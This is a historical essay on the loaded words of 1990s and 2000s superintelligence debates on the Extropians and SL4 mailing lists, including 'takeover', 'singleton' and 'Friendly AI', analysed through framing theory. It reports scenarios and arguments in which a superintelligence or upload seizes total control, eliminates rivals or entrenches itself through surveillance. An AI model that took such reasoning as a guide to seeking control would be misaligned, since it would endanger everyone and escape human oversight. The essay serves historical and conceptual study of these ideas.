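# Loaded words in early debates about superintelligence: takeover, singleton, Friendly AI and benevolent dictator

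## Who was arguing, where, and how can a word shape a strategy?

In the late 1990s a small circle of programmers, philosophers, economists and enthusiasts argued by email about what would happen if machines became far more capable than people. They needed names for things that did not yet exist, and borrowed many from politics and ordinary speech. They said an AI might "take over", and called a world with a single decision-maker at the top a "singleton". An AI whose goals stayed good for humanity was "Friendly", with a capital F, and anyone who distrusted giving such a machine power over everybody could call it a "benevolent dictator".

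Several of these words expressed praise or condemnation of what they named, and participants often argued over the words themselves. Some participants, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later reached a far larger public, as did some of the vocabulary. Many of the original posts survive, so readers can see what people meant by each word when it was new and whether it changed anybody's plans.

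### The forums

The Extropians email list opened in 1991. It grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Morrow had started in 1988. The magazine, named after a made-up opposite of "entropy", promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait of the group by an AI researcher who had briefly joined the list, puts the first print run at 50 copies. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) reports that many people in the mid-1990s first met transhumanist ideas through the institute's list.

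Traffic on the list varied widely. May (1996) recalled in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* that for most of 1993 it was busier than Cypherpunks, a lively list on cryptography and privacy. Subscribers complained about noise, the organisers tried ratings and posting quotas, and May, one of the most active contributors, left. The list's own figures, which NetSurfer (1994) forwarded to Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, show 24 messages from 21 people in late May and early June 1994. The list revived after it moved in July 1996 to a new server with an archive. That archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announces a tool for browsing it. The same page lists notable members, including Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky, the nanotechnology theorist Eric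 Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, and Julian Assange.

The Extropians list could also draw in outsiders. For the debate collected in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people, including the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian, to comment on the ideas of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. For two weeks in September 1998, anyone on the list could join in.

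Yudkowsky wanted something more practical. In April 1999 he announced a restricted list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about superhuman intelligence as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (1999) complained in *LIST* that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now and that none of them had the resources to do it. The new list's rules excluded ethics, apart from brief citations, and the question "whether a future is desirable in principle". Anyone who wanted to discuss these could go back to the Extropians. Goertzel traces the founding of the Singularity Institute to discussions on this list. The institute began in 2000 with the aim of bringing about superhuman intelligence sooner by building an AI that could improve itself, and safety became its central purpose only later.

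SL4 followed, with a first message on 6 February 2000 according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can think about calmly. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, recalls the list as an offshoot of the Extropians that mainly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle any intellectual task a person can. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described the moderated list as a "topic focus" list, as opposed to a "free speech" list, and said advanced topics were preferred. Ben Goertzel ran a separate AGI list in the 2000s, where discussion was more about how to build such a machine.

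Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to serve transhumanists "across the political spectrum" and to make the movement more respectable in universities. By 2005, Bostrom reports, it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and much of its activity was online discussion. The argument later moved to blogs. Hanson's Overcoming Bias began in 2006, with Yudkowsky as a main contributor. Yudkowsky's posts there grew into LessWrong, a community site that opened in 2009. Many of LessWrong's early readers came from the older lists.

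### The ideas they shared

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting one, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In Yudkowsky's version, programmers write a "seed AI", a fairly modest program that makes itself smarter by modifying its own code.

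People used "singularity" more loosely, for two different claims. In *The Extropian Principles*, a statement of the group's creed that he posted to the list, More (1996) used it to mean a time when life would be so different, and changing so fast, that nobody today could foresee what lay beyond. Bostrom notes that people came to use it for a narrower prediction, that self-improving AI will transform the world within a very short time. A person can accept either claim and reject the other, and the choice affects how they plan. Someone who thinks the future is unforeseeable has little reason to plan for it in detail, while someone who expects self-improving AI has an obvious place to start, the AI itself.

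The participants also disagreed about speed. In a "hard takeoff" an AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability in perhaps days or hours. In a "soft takeoff" this takes years or decades, which gives other people, firms and machines time to react or keep up. After a hard takeoff the first such AI might have no rivals, so its goals would matter more than almost anything else. In a soft takeoff, law, trade and the balance of power could still play a part. Two people who seem to be arguing about dictatorship may therefore actually disagree about how fast a takeoff would be.

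The first superhuman mind could be an uploaded human instead of an AI. Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. Bostrom describes scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running a model of that network on a powerful computer. An uploaded person might run faster than a biological one, and it might be possible to improve them. Power could then end up with a particular person who already had friends and political views before the scan.

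### Why central control was a fighting matter

Many Extropians objected to central control on political grounds before anyone asked who or what would exercise it. More (1991) set out the theory behind this objection in *Order Without Orderers*. He distinguished constructed orders, such as a car or a computer program, from "spontaneous orders" that nobody designs, such as languages, living things and markets. He argued that a central planner cannot replace a market because much of what producers know is tacit knowledge that they could not put into words. Prices carry that knowledge without anyone having to explain it. The statistics a planner does collect are already out of date when they arrive. He thought planners could not coordinate all the information "no matter how powerful their data processing capacities".

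A believer in superintelligence has reason to doubt that last claim. But More also had a moral argument, which does not depend on how clever the planner is. In the 1996 *Principles*, he wrote that coercion was unacceptable, even for the good of the whole or to protect the person coerced: "We seek neither to rule others nor to be ruled." For a reader who agreed, calling a dictator "benevolent" did very little to excuse the dictatorship.

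The creed softened within two years. Version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) still opposed coercive central control, but it replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". The earlier text had looked forward to a society that would evolve away from democracy towards a market-coordinated system of distributed power. The new one disclaimed attachment to any particular economic structure and allowed people to submit to restrictive arrangements by consent, provided they could leave. In 1996 More had denied that any group of experts could understand and control the complexity of an economy and society. In 1998 he denied it for a society "composed of other individuals like themselves". Whether or not he was thinking of machines, the added words limit the argument to planners who are no cleverer than the people they plan for.

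Not every subscriber was a libertarian, but Goertzel thought the "vast majority" of Extropians were radical libertarians. He was not a neutral witness, since he had clashed with others on the list in the mid-1990s after suggesting that compassion was a universal ethical value. By his account, he got some flames and a few refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, the novelist of heroic individualism, before everyone returned to their earlier discussion. At the time, the list charged a fee after the first 30 days, and he chose not to pay it. Still, the documents support his view of the group's general outlook. The reading list in the 1996 *Principles* includes Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, and in an interview with The Observer (1995) More proposed privatising the air as an answer to environmental worries.

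Yudkowsky shared some of this outlook. Goertzel reports that Yudkowsky traced his libertarianism partly to childhood, when loving, well-meaning adults harmed him because they did not understand him. Yudkowsky later described the Sysop Scenario, in which a superintelligence polices the physical world from the background. The word "dictator" combines two separate questions that critics could ask about this idea: whether any mind could know enough to run things well, and whether it would have the right to.

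### Loaded terms, frames and frame disputes

In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the idea of a "persuasive definition", which gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotional force more or less unchanged. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells his example, in which two people discuss a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he has little education and makes few literary references. The other replies that he has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and is therefore a man of deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker keeps "culture" as a term of praise but changes its meaning so that it applies to the friend.

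The same article fairly criticizes how Stevenson told the story. The first speaker also relies on a definition, an older and more prestigious one, and uses it to shut the friend out. That definition passes for plain description only because it is familiar. The criticism also applies to arguments about AI, where a critic who says "dictator" has chosen a description, as has a designer who says "Friendly".

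A loaded term describes something and judges it at the same time. People can exploit one by keeping the tone and changing the sense, as with "culture", or by keeping the sense and changing the tone, using a kinder or nastier word for the same arrangement. Stevenson called the second method "persuasive quasi-definition". Neither method is always deceptive. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, argues that a redefinition is legitimate when the speaker makes clear which theory it comes from and gives a reason for attaching the new sense to the old word. It misleads when the listener cannot tell that the meaning has changed. By that standard, a defined term such as "Friendly" with a capital F is acceptable among people who have read the definition, but riskier among people who have only heard the word.

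Some words also imply a whole account of a problem. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. His example is the cold war frame in American news. In that frame, a foreign civil war was a problem, communist rebels were its cause and deserved condemnation, and the solution was American support for the other side. What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman adds that once a term is established, a speaker who avoids it may lose credibility or not be understood.

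Entman illustrates how framing affects choices with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as certain to save 200 people, 72 per cent of participants chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. Unlike those two descriptions, "singleton" and "dictatorship" differ in meaning, so a person who accepts one and rejects the other may be responding to a real difference. He also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience.

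Movements also quarrel internally over frames. The sociologist Robert Benford studied these "frame disputes" in the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, including in a 1993 paper. The activists agreed that nuclear war was the danger but fought bitterly over what to blame: moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, a review of the field, Benford and Snow (2000) add that a group's diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies it will consider reasonable. A peace group that blames the defence industry is unlikely to be satisfied with a treaty that leaves the industry alone. Similarly, someone who sees the danger of AI as "takeover" will look for ways to stop one party getting ahead, while someone who sees it as unfriendly goals will want to work on the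 goals.

### How to tell whether a word mattered

It is hard to show that a loaded word in an old post had any effect, because the writer may have already held the opinion and picked the word to match. Four kinds of evidence can help show this.

1. A participant says that the word misled people. This is direct testimony, but the witness often has a stake in it. "You misunderstood my term" is a convenient reply to a critic who understood it perfectly well.
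2. People drop the word and keep the plan. That suggests the word was causing trouble of its own. The plan has to stay the same for this to count: More's move from "spontaneous order" to "open society" fails the test, because he loosened the commitment to markets at the same time.
3. Two people share a forecast but split over the word. If both expect one AI to end up in control, and only one of them will call that a dictatorship, they are not disagreeing about the future. They may still have different values.
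4. An experiment changes only the word. Random assignment can isolate the effect of a label, as some recent surveys about AI have tried to do, although the answers of survey respondents today are weak evidence about subscribers in 2001.

The archives limit how far anyone can apply the first three. Subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep its early discussions private, so most of the first five years is not public. There is a gap of about a year and a half between the old archive and the successor list's archive. Yudkowsky asked members of the Singularitarian list to treat posts as semi-confidential unless marked public. Nobody knows how much people settled in private mail. On SL4, moderation affected which posts appeared.

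Some people read the discussions but never wrote, and others left. An archive can make a group look more united than it was, because people put off by the tone stop posting. By his own rough estimate, Goertzel's message about compassion dates from 1995 or 1996, which is around the time the public archive begins or earlier. Most of what is known about that exchange comes from Goertzel, who left the group.

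## What did "taking over" mean in the 1990s, and what did it make people plan?

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked whether uploads might take over, and he had a very large number of them in mind. The article, published in *Extropy*, drew on discussions on the Extropians list. Hanson supposed that uploading would become possible before anybody understood how a brain thinks, and that uploads could be copied at will. An uploaded contract lawyer willing to work for little could copy herself until lawyers' pay fell to the least she would accept. Wages would drop for everyone, but total wealth would grow, so people who owned shares or other capital could still end up richer.

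Hanson then considered what would happen if the uploads decided "to take over by force", refusing to repay their loans and grabbing other people's capital. He compared this with short people rising up tonight to kill all the tall ones. They don't, he argued, because some of their best friends are tall, and because they know that blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property. If politicians felt forced to act, he thought they should tax uploads moderately and not ban them. He also opposed delay, because computers would keep getting cheaper, which would give the first few uploads a bigger advantage and make the change more sudden.

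In Hanson's article, takeover is a political risk with political remedies. Those remedies depend on nobody yet being able to redesign a mind, so that uploads remain recognisably human and have reasons to trade. He said this era would end once people could build human-level AI or substantially modify brains, and that it was hard to see beyond that point. Most of what the list later called "taking over" concerned the period after that.

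### Finishing first

By 1998 some contributors used "taking over" for something a single mind would do because it arrived early. In May Clemmensen (1998) predicted that the first superintelligence, or "SI", would start as one person working with a computer and would rapidly improve its computer half. He saw no reason to expect a second "prior to the first SI taking over the world". He treated the takeover as a result of arriving first and gave no separate argument for it. When another subscriber, Paul Hughes, asked whether he meant that only one mind would be left, Clemmensen said yes, but called this one of a wide range of possibilities. He admitted that he had assumed an instantaneous change and a single resulting entity without spending much time on the alternatives.

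Contributors often called such minds "Powers", a word that describes only their strength. It comes from Vinge's 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which researchers release a malevolent Power called the Blight. Contributors called becoming a Power "transcending" or "ascending", which made it sound like an advance.

The discussion of Vinge's ideas in September 1998 began with an argument about who would be upgraded. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity discussion has begun*, asked participants to clarify which claims they were debating before they went much further. Two posts had already arrived. In the first, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled having been sure that the Powers would be ethical and would upgrade him. He still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wrote that people made the future but did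 not command it. He wanted to go ahead anyway, because sooner or later some generation would have to choose between the Singularity and extinction.

In the second post, six hours later, a contributor who signed himself den Otter (1998) replied that people could command the future "if we finish the dash for SI in first place". He thought transhumanists had a head start because hardly anyone else understood what was coming. He proposed that they watch the relevant technologies, acquire wealth "by any effective means" and set up a research facility. It would aim to turn humans into superintelligences by gradually uploading and augmenting them, rather than starting from AI.

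Yudkowsky answered that the Extropians had no money or power, and that he could not command the future even if he had the complete source code of a seed AI. He said that enhancing humans would take at least a decade, probably more, and that the world might not last until then. He also trusted humans "even less" than he trusted AIs.

Den Otter was trying to ascend before any other person or machine, while Yudkowsky was trying to succeed before a war fought with nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. Yudkowsky didn't mind if den Otter got there first. As he put it in August 1999, "my success counts as your failure but your success counts as my success".

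Vinge's thesis did not require a single winner. In a reply that Hanson posted, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that progress after it would be harder to understand. He said the form of the world that followed was "not at all specified". He called it foolish to bet on his ranking of scenarios, but he ranked first a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution", a path he associated with distributed systems.

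### The upload plan

In September 1998 den Otter expanded the plan by proposing a "Singularity Club" whose members would pool their resources, watch one another closely, and all upload and augment themselves at the same time. They might move to space while they waited, to avoid a war on Earth. Once they had uploaded, den Otter wrote, "all bets are off". By August 1999 den Otter also planned to test uploading, first on animals and then on human volunteers who did not grasp what it could make of them, perhaps keen gamers. Non-sentient AIs might keep the members at the same level for a while after the upload, though "sooner or later it's every upload for himself".

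The plan required holding AI back. In March 1999 den Otter wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself". Another subscriber, Michael Lorrey, pointed out that if everyone guarded against even one Power getting there first, nobody would ever upload. He suggested screening candidates with lie detectors and having them take something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that the most dangerous people would beat the tests or bribe the examiners, and that even a benevolent person might become a genocidal Power.

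If so, the members of the club could not trust one another either. Den Otter's answer was to rely on equal strength, because he thought several new superintelligences would probably settle for a compromise. That hope is reasonable while they stay equal, but by his own account they would not stay equal for long.

Yudkowsky attacked the timetable. He expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020, uploading in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060. He argued that Den Otter would therefore have to prevent a nanotechnological war for decades, and stop both AI researchers and dictators from getting ahead of him. Den Otter replied that only the first wave of uploads mattered to him, so he needed to hold back AI for just 20 years. This was "still very hard", but he thought it possible for a limited number of people. He added, with a winking face, that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an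 AI would not be difficult. Yudkowsky continued the joke with "One bullet", but said that this would delay AI by only a few years.

### Would a superintelligence need anyone else?

Den Otter thought that any rational superintelligence would want total control, because competitors could threaten it. He was surprised that so many libertarians were ready to put themselves at the mercy of a machine. More (1999), whose creed rejected rulers of any kind, objected that den Otter's argument rested on a zero-sum assumption, under which one party can gain only what another loses. By that reasoning, he wrote, adults should keep children ignorant and Americans should fear a prosperous Africa. He argued that even very powerful minds should benefit from "cooperation and exchange", and said he would not want total control even for himself.

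Den Otter replied that a mind able to expand itself at will would not need company or colleagues, so other minds would be worth nothing to it. Their value would in fact be negative, den Otter argued, because they would use up resources and might attack it. Yudkowsky agreed with the first part of this argument. In another post the same day, he argued that cooperation was not inherently efficient, because two similar minds duplicate each other's work.

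The two opponents shared the assumption that made a world with one winner seem natural. More's examples do not refute it, because Africans and children cannot be replaced by extra computing modules, and den Otter's superintelligence could build as many modules as it liked. But More was right that den Otter had moved rather quickly from "does not need others" to "will eliminate them". Eliminating rivals also carries risks, especially for a mind that cannot be sure of winning.

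But More shared den Otter's preference for augmenting humans. He wrote that some superintelligences might want to wipe people out, and that it made sense to meet them "from a position of strength". He wanted to "*become* something better" rather than be superseded by it.

Part of this argument was about a word. Yudkowsky had called altruism "the default state of intelligence", by which he meant choosing correctly and acting on truth. Den Otter said that in his dictionary this was called common sense, and suggested another term "to avoid confusion". Yudkowsky said "Okay" and described a reasoning system that could choose between options without any initial goals. The change of wording settled very little, and they went on disagreeing about whether such a system would put its own survival first.

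### Ten per cent against one

On 25 July 1999 Yudkowsky compared uploading with AI in a post that Hughes (1999) quoted the next day. He gave den Otter an "extremely optimistic" 1 per cent chance of being among the first six people to upload, and gave AIs an "extremely pessimistic" 10 per cent chance of being benevolent. He concluded that it was "10 times better to concentrate on AI".

The first percentage is one man's chance of getting a place, and the second is the chance that AIs, once built, treat people well. They are comparable only from den Otter's personal point of view, and only if a place among the first six guarantees survival and no one else survives. Three days later Yudkowsky called the smaller figure simply "a 1% probability of success". Den Otter objected that the group could have 600 or 6,000 members. He put the chance of survival under his plan at better than 10 per cent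 for everyone and up to 50 per cent for those taking part.

Let *p* be the chance of success through AI and *q* the chance through uploading. If success is equally good on either path and nothing else matters, AI is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

| Estimates | AI (*p*) | Upload plan (*q*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's argument | 10% | 1% | AI, by ten to one |
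| Yudkowsky's low figure, den Otter's for everyone | 10% | just over 10% | Uploading, narrowly |
| Yudkowsky's low figure, den Otter's best for members | 10% | 50% | Uploading, by five to one |
| Yudkowsky's central figure, den Otter's best for members | 50% | 50% | Neither |

If AI's chance is 10 per cent, the upload plan becomes the better choice once its own chance passes 10 per cent. But 10 per cent was Yudkowsky's low figure for AI. His actual estimate was 50 per cent, although on 1 August he admitted that it was 10 per cent on some days and 70 on others. Even den Otter's most hopeful figure for his own members only matches the 50 per cent estimate.

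The world also has to last until uploading arrives. On Yudkowsky's dates, that is 20 years after AI, with nanotechnology available throughout. If the yearly risk of a final war is *r*, the upload plan has to satisfy *q* × (1 − *r*)^20 > *p*. With *p* at 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, *q* must exceed about 12 per cent. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, it must exceed about 82 per cent, and the plan is hopeless. The two men disagreed about how great the danger of war was. Den Otter observed that nobody had fought a nuclear war in over 50 years and that most people would probably survive one anyway, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear powers were few, had armed gradually and could retaliate, whereas with nanotechnology one man in a laboratory could acquire a complete arsenal within hours.

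Den Otter also argued that if death is the most likely outcome, an extra decade of life is worth having. Yudkowsky calculated that humanity had so far lived about five trillion person-years, so another decade for six billion people would add roughly 1 per cent. That compares the decade with the past, but the choice depended on how much a successful future would be worth. Suppose somebody values success as much as *V* years of ordinary life, and that waiting for uploading gives them 20 more years for certain. At the original odds, AI is worth 0.10*V* and the upload plan 20 + 0.01*V*. Waiting is better if *V* is below about 220, so a person who wants a long but ordinary life should wait. Den Otter wanted "eternal bliss", which is presumably worth more than 220 years, so the extra decade was a weak argument given his own goal.

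Delay might also have improved the odds that AI would turn out well. Yudkowsky called the probability of a friendly superintelligence "absolute", and suggested that den Otter favoured uploading because its odds merely looked like something he could increase. But if people could use the time to make AI safer, waiting would be worthwhile even if it halved the world's chance of surviving that long, provided it more than doubled the chance that AI would turn out well.

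In January 2000 den Otter suggested assuming a 50 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" replied Yudkowsky (2000). Den Otter explained that he privately thought the risk was much greater, and that even 50 per cent was bad enough. They could accept the same estimate and still favour opposite plans because they disagreed about what would happen if AI were delayed and about what they wanted to survive. Yudkowsky had said that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived. The quarrel continued that March in a thread named after them.

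### Options outside the race

Other people on the list raised alternatives. Hughes asked why there could not be an open-source movement for nanotechnology as well as for AI, so that governments and companies would not develop it in secret. Edwin Evans suggested in September 1999 that governments might ban assemblers, the machines that would build things atom by atom. He argued that if Japan and a few other countries joined in, they might postpone a catastrophe, since development took a lot of money and organisation, and that regulation would only get harder later.

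Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, answered that bans would leave the technology to "renegade states and criminals". He also predicted that politicians frightened about one technology would notice the others, so anyone who asked for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". Den Otter called suppressing nuclear proliferation "a *great* idea", but he expected armies to ignore a civilian ban and said there were better ways of curbing AI, which he did not name.

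After considering the nuclear example, Yudkowsky refined his position: he opposed suppressing research, but favoured stopping dangerous technology from spreading once somebody had it. If Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, succeeded, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" to keep the technology from anyone else. He thought the "good guys" should have done the same with nuclear weapons. He doubted that Zyvex would have the resources, but did not withdraw the principle. His planning document *The Plan to Singularity* likewise defined the Singularitarians' goal as the existence of at least one transhuman powerful enough to prevent catastrophe.

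A subscriber posting as mark@unicorn.com (1999) was appalled by "all these control freaks and their desire to take over the world", and named Yudkowsky and den Otter as the most obvious examples on the list. It made little difference to the subscriber that one of them wanted to become a Power and the other wanted somebody responsible to get there first. In a related exchange that month, another contributor argued that libertarians who rejected any means of regulating megalomaniacs would be defenceless against a patient one. This contributor specified "external" rather than central regulation.

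A treaty also needs inspectors, and Bradbury (1999) pointed out that uranium mines and rocket launchers are hard to hide, while biotechnology and nanotechnology can work at a very small scale. This is a serious objection to a ban, and it doesn't depend on the vocabulary of winning. More's picture of superintelligences trading with one another was the closest the list came to a balance among many AIs. Den Otter's club was also a balance, but only among its members. Turchin and Denkenberger's later survey of ways to prevent dangerous AI worldwide lists a ban, a first AI that prevents all others, and a network of AIs that police each other. In 1999 the two main disputants focused mostly on who or what should come first. They required any alternative to hold against every defector, but applied this test less strictly to their own plans.

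### Takeover in Bostrom's list of catastrophes

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted the ways humanity could lose its future. "Bangs" are sudden disasters that cause extinction. In "shrieks", some form of posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. He put "take-over by a transcending upload" among the shrieks. In this scenario, one upload improves itself so quickly that everyone else is left at a human level. It then stops others from uploading, and the world comes to reflect the preferences of a single egoist.

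Bostrom also listed among the shrieks a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out mistaken goals. He put a badly programmed superintelligence that exterminates humanity among the bangs. A repressive world government is another shriek, and he noted that a small group could create one if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

Den Otter feared that someone else would ascend first. Under Bostrom's classification, the outcome could be a catastrophe no matter who won. A group of early uploads that shut everyone else out would be one, even if all its members got exactly what they wanted.

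## Why did Bostrom coin "singleton", and did the word stay neutral?

The Extropians had no settled word for the state of the world that might follow a takeover. In July 1998 Clemmensen argued that only one superintelligence would matter, and that natural selection would not apply to it because selection needs a population. Hanson replied that he was "not at all sure" what a "singular" superintelligence meant. He found it hard to picture a grand entity in which no part ever copied itself or varied, and he asked whether it would at least be built from modules.

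Bostrom (1997) had approached a similar idea differently in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, where he asked whether advanced civilisations might all drift towards a few end states. He imagined a world in which one of two religions was bound to win. The winner would dominate the Earth and then turn as much of the cosmos as it could into objects of worship, such as giant centrifuges spinning trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god. He called the end states "attractors" and the paths to them "tracks", but did not yet use the word "singleton".

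Bostrom explained "singleton" on the list while correcting Yudkowsky. On 7 September 1998, *List of Zone Barriers* (Yudkowsky 1998) gave 14 reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone, and credited Bostrom with a theory of "noncompetitive" ecology. Bostrom replied the next day that this description could mislead, because a singleton could choose to run a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside itself. He repeated his earlier definition of a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", limited only by nature and its own standards. His "singleton thesis" was that "a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future".

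In late November Bostrom was "still looking for a really good definition" of "singleton", but he said that one could contain many independent minds, including human ones. He had in mind a world that wasted nothing on a global scale, whatever its goal. The goal might be to let humans and posthumans live as they liked without coercion.

Another subscriber, Peter McCluskey, thought that "noncoercive world government" was the right name for this, and that the phrase sounded odd because such a government was so hard to achieve. Bostrom replied that if people lived as uploads, a singleton could arrange their surroundings so that nobody could physically harm anyone else, steal, or forcibly keep others from joining a community they had chosen. It wouldn't have to threaten thieves, because theft would be impossible. That is a good answer to the charge that a government must coerce people by threatening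 them. But somebody would still have to decide what counted as harm and who owned what, and McCluskey's term drew attention to that in a way that "singleton" did not.

### The published definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) said he took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist if they were too far apart to affect one another.

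Bostrom's forecast had become more cautious. His "singleton hypothesis" held that intelligent life from Earth will *eventually* form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not, but no longer said it would happen soon. The 1998 thesis had also said that the singleton would be permanent, whereas he now said only that surveillance and mind control might make permanence possible.

The two definitions give different answers in some cases. In 2005, Bostrom listed the last four cases below as possible singletons. He mentioned the United Nations only to call it and the League of Nations the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government.

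| Case | 1998 definition | 2005 definition |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations today | No: its member states limit what it can do | No: it cannot tax people, allocate territory or defend its own supremacy |
| Democratic world republic | Yes, if it has no outside competitors | Yes, if it can also defeat coups and secession |
| World dictatorship | Yes, even if a coup is likely | Only if the regime can hold off rivals at home |
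| Dominant AI | Yes | Yes, even if it rarely uses its powers |
| Self-enforcing moral code | Doubtful: a code is hardly "a power" | Yes, if it is universal and coordinates the whole world |

A world government that had no outside rivals but could not collect taxes or stop a civil war would count as a singleton under Bostrom's 1998 definition, but not under his 2005 one.

Bostrom described a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow it and can catch those who cheat, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to make world society act towards common goals, the result is a singleton, even though nobody is giving orders. To include such cases, he used "agency" in a broad sense that could cover a set of shared values together with everybody who holds them.

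### The case for having one

Bostrom grouped these arrangements together because all of them could solve global coordination problems. One is an arms race, which is expensive even without a war and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. Another is that one state, group or person might gain a decisive lead in technology and use it to harm or rob everybody else. The winner might then form a singleton, but Bostrom argued that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. On this view, creating a singleton early could be a defence against takeover.

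His third example came from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), which Hanson announced on the list that March. The paper models a wave of colonists spreading between the stars. "Seeds" land, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, selection leaves only the colonists with the highest average speed near the front.

This favours haste. Suppose that stars are 10 light years apart and that seeds travel at half the speed of light, so that each trip takes 20 years. Colonists who stop for 5 years before sending out new seeds advance 10 light years every 25 years, while those who stop for 20 years take 40. After 100,000 years the first group has travelled 40,000 light years and the second only 25,000. Everyone at the front is descended from people who hurried, no matter how many of the original colonists would have preferred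 to settle down. Colonists at the front therefore come under pressure to use more and more of what they find to travel further, which is the "burning" in Hanson's title.

The result depends on how many generations the colonisation takes. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson assumed short hops and therefore a great many generations. If colonists can cross very long distances in one trip, there are few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies. Hanson (2008) himself wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and noted that in nature coordination is only local, within a body or a tribe.

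The last problem is human evolution. Bostrom began an essay on it in 2001 and finished it in 2004 as *The Future of Human Evolution*. In an announcement that Michael Wilson quoted on SL4, Bostrom said the essay was about how some "upward" evolutionary paths could lead to dystopia. Selection favours the traits that leave the most descendants, and these need not be the traits that people value. If two populations start at the same size, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 1 per cent because it spends more on art and leisure, the first will outnumber the second by about a thousand to one after 700 years. The slower group cannot prevent this by setting a good example, but a singleton could by changing what the whole population is rewarded for.

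These are serious problems, but they support a singleton partly because of how Bostrom defined the word. Hanson's race happens only if nobody can enforce property rights. It would stop if all the colonists followed a self-enforcing code of property. Under the 2005 definition, a code that coordinated them well enough would itself be a singleton. So "only a singleton can solve this" may mean little more than "only worldwide coordination can solve this", which few people would dispute about a worldwide problem. The claim becomes controversial when a reader takes it to mean that the world needs a single government or machine.

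### The case against

Bostrom acknowledged that the main danger is a singleton turning bad. States can turn bad too, but when a singleton does, "a whole civilization goes bad". He also listed what usually limits the damage when one state fails. Competitors overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people leave. Inventions made elsewhere filter in, and better-run societies give reformers something to copy. None of these checks works if there are no outside societies. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but this would protect people only while the singleton remained good.

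Some singletons would also bring extra bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force could start a war with those who resisted. Bostrom added that trying to prevent one could have drawbacks too. A singleton's possible permanence matters more than these drawbacks, because a bad one with good enough surveillance might never fall. A divided world can try again after a mistake, provided it avoids destroying itself.

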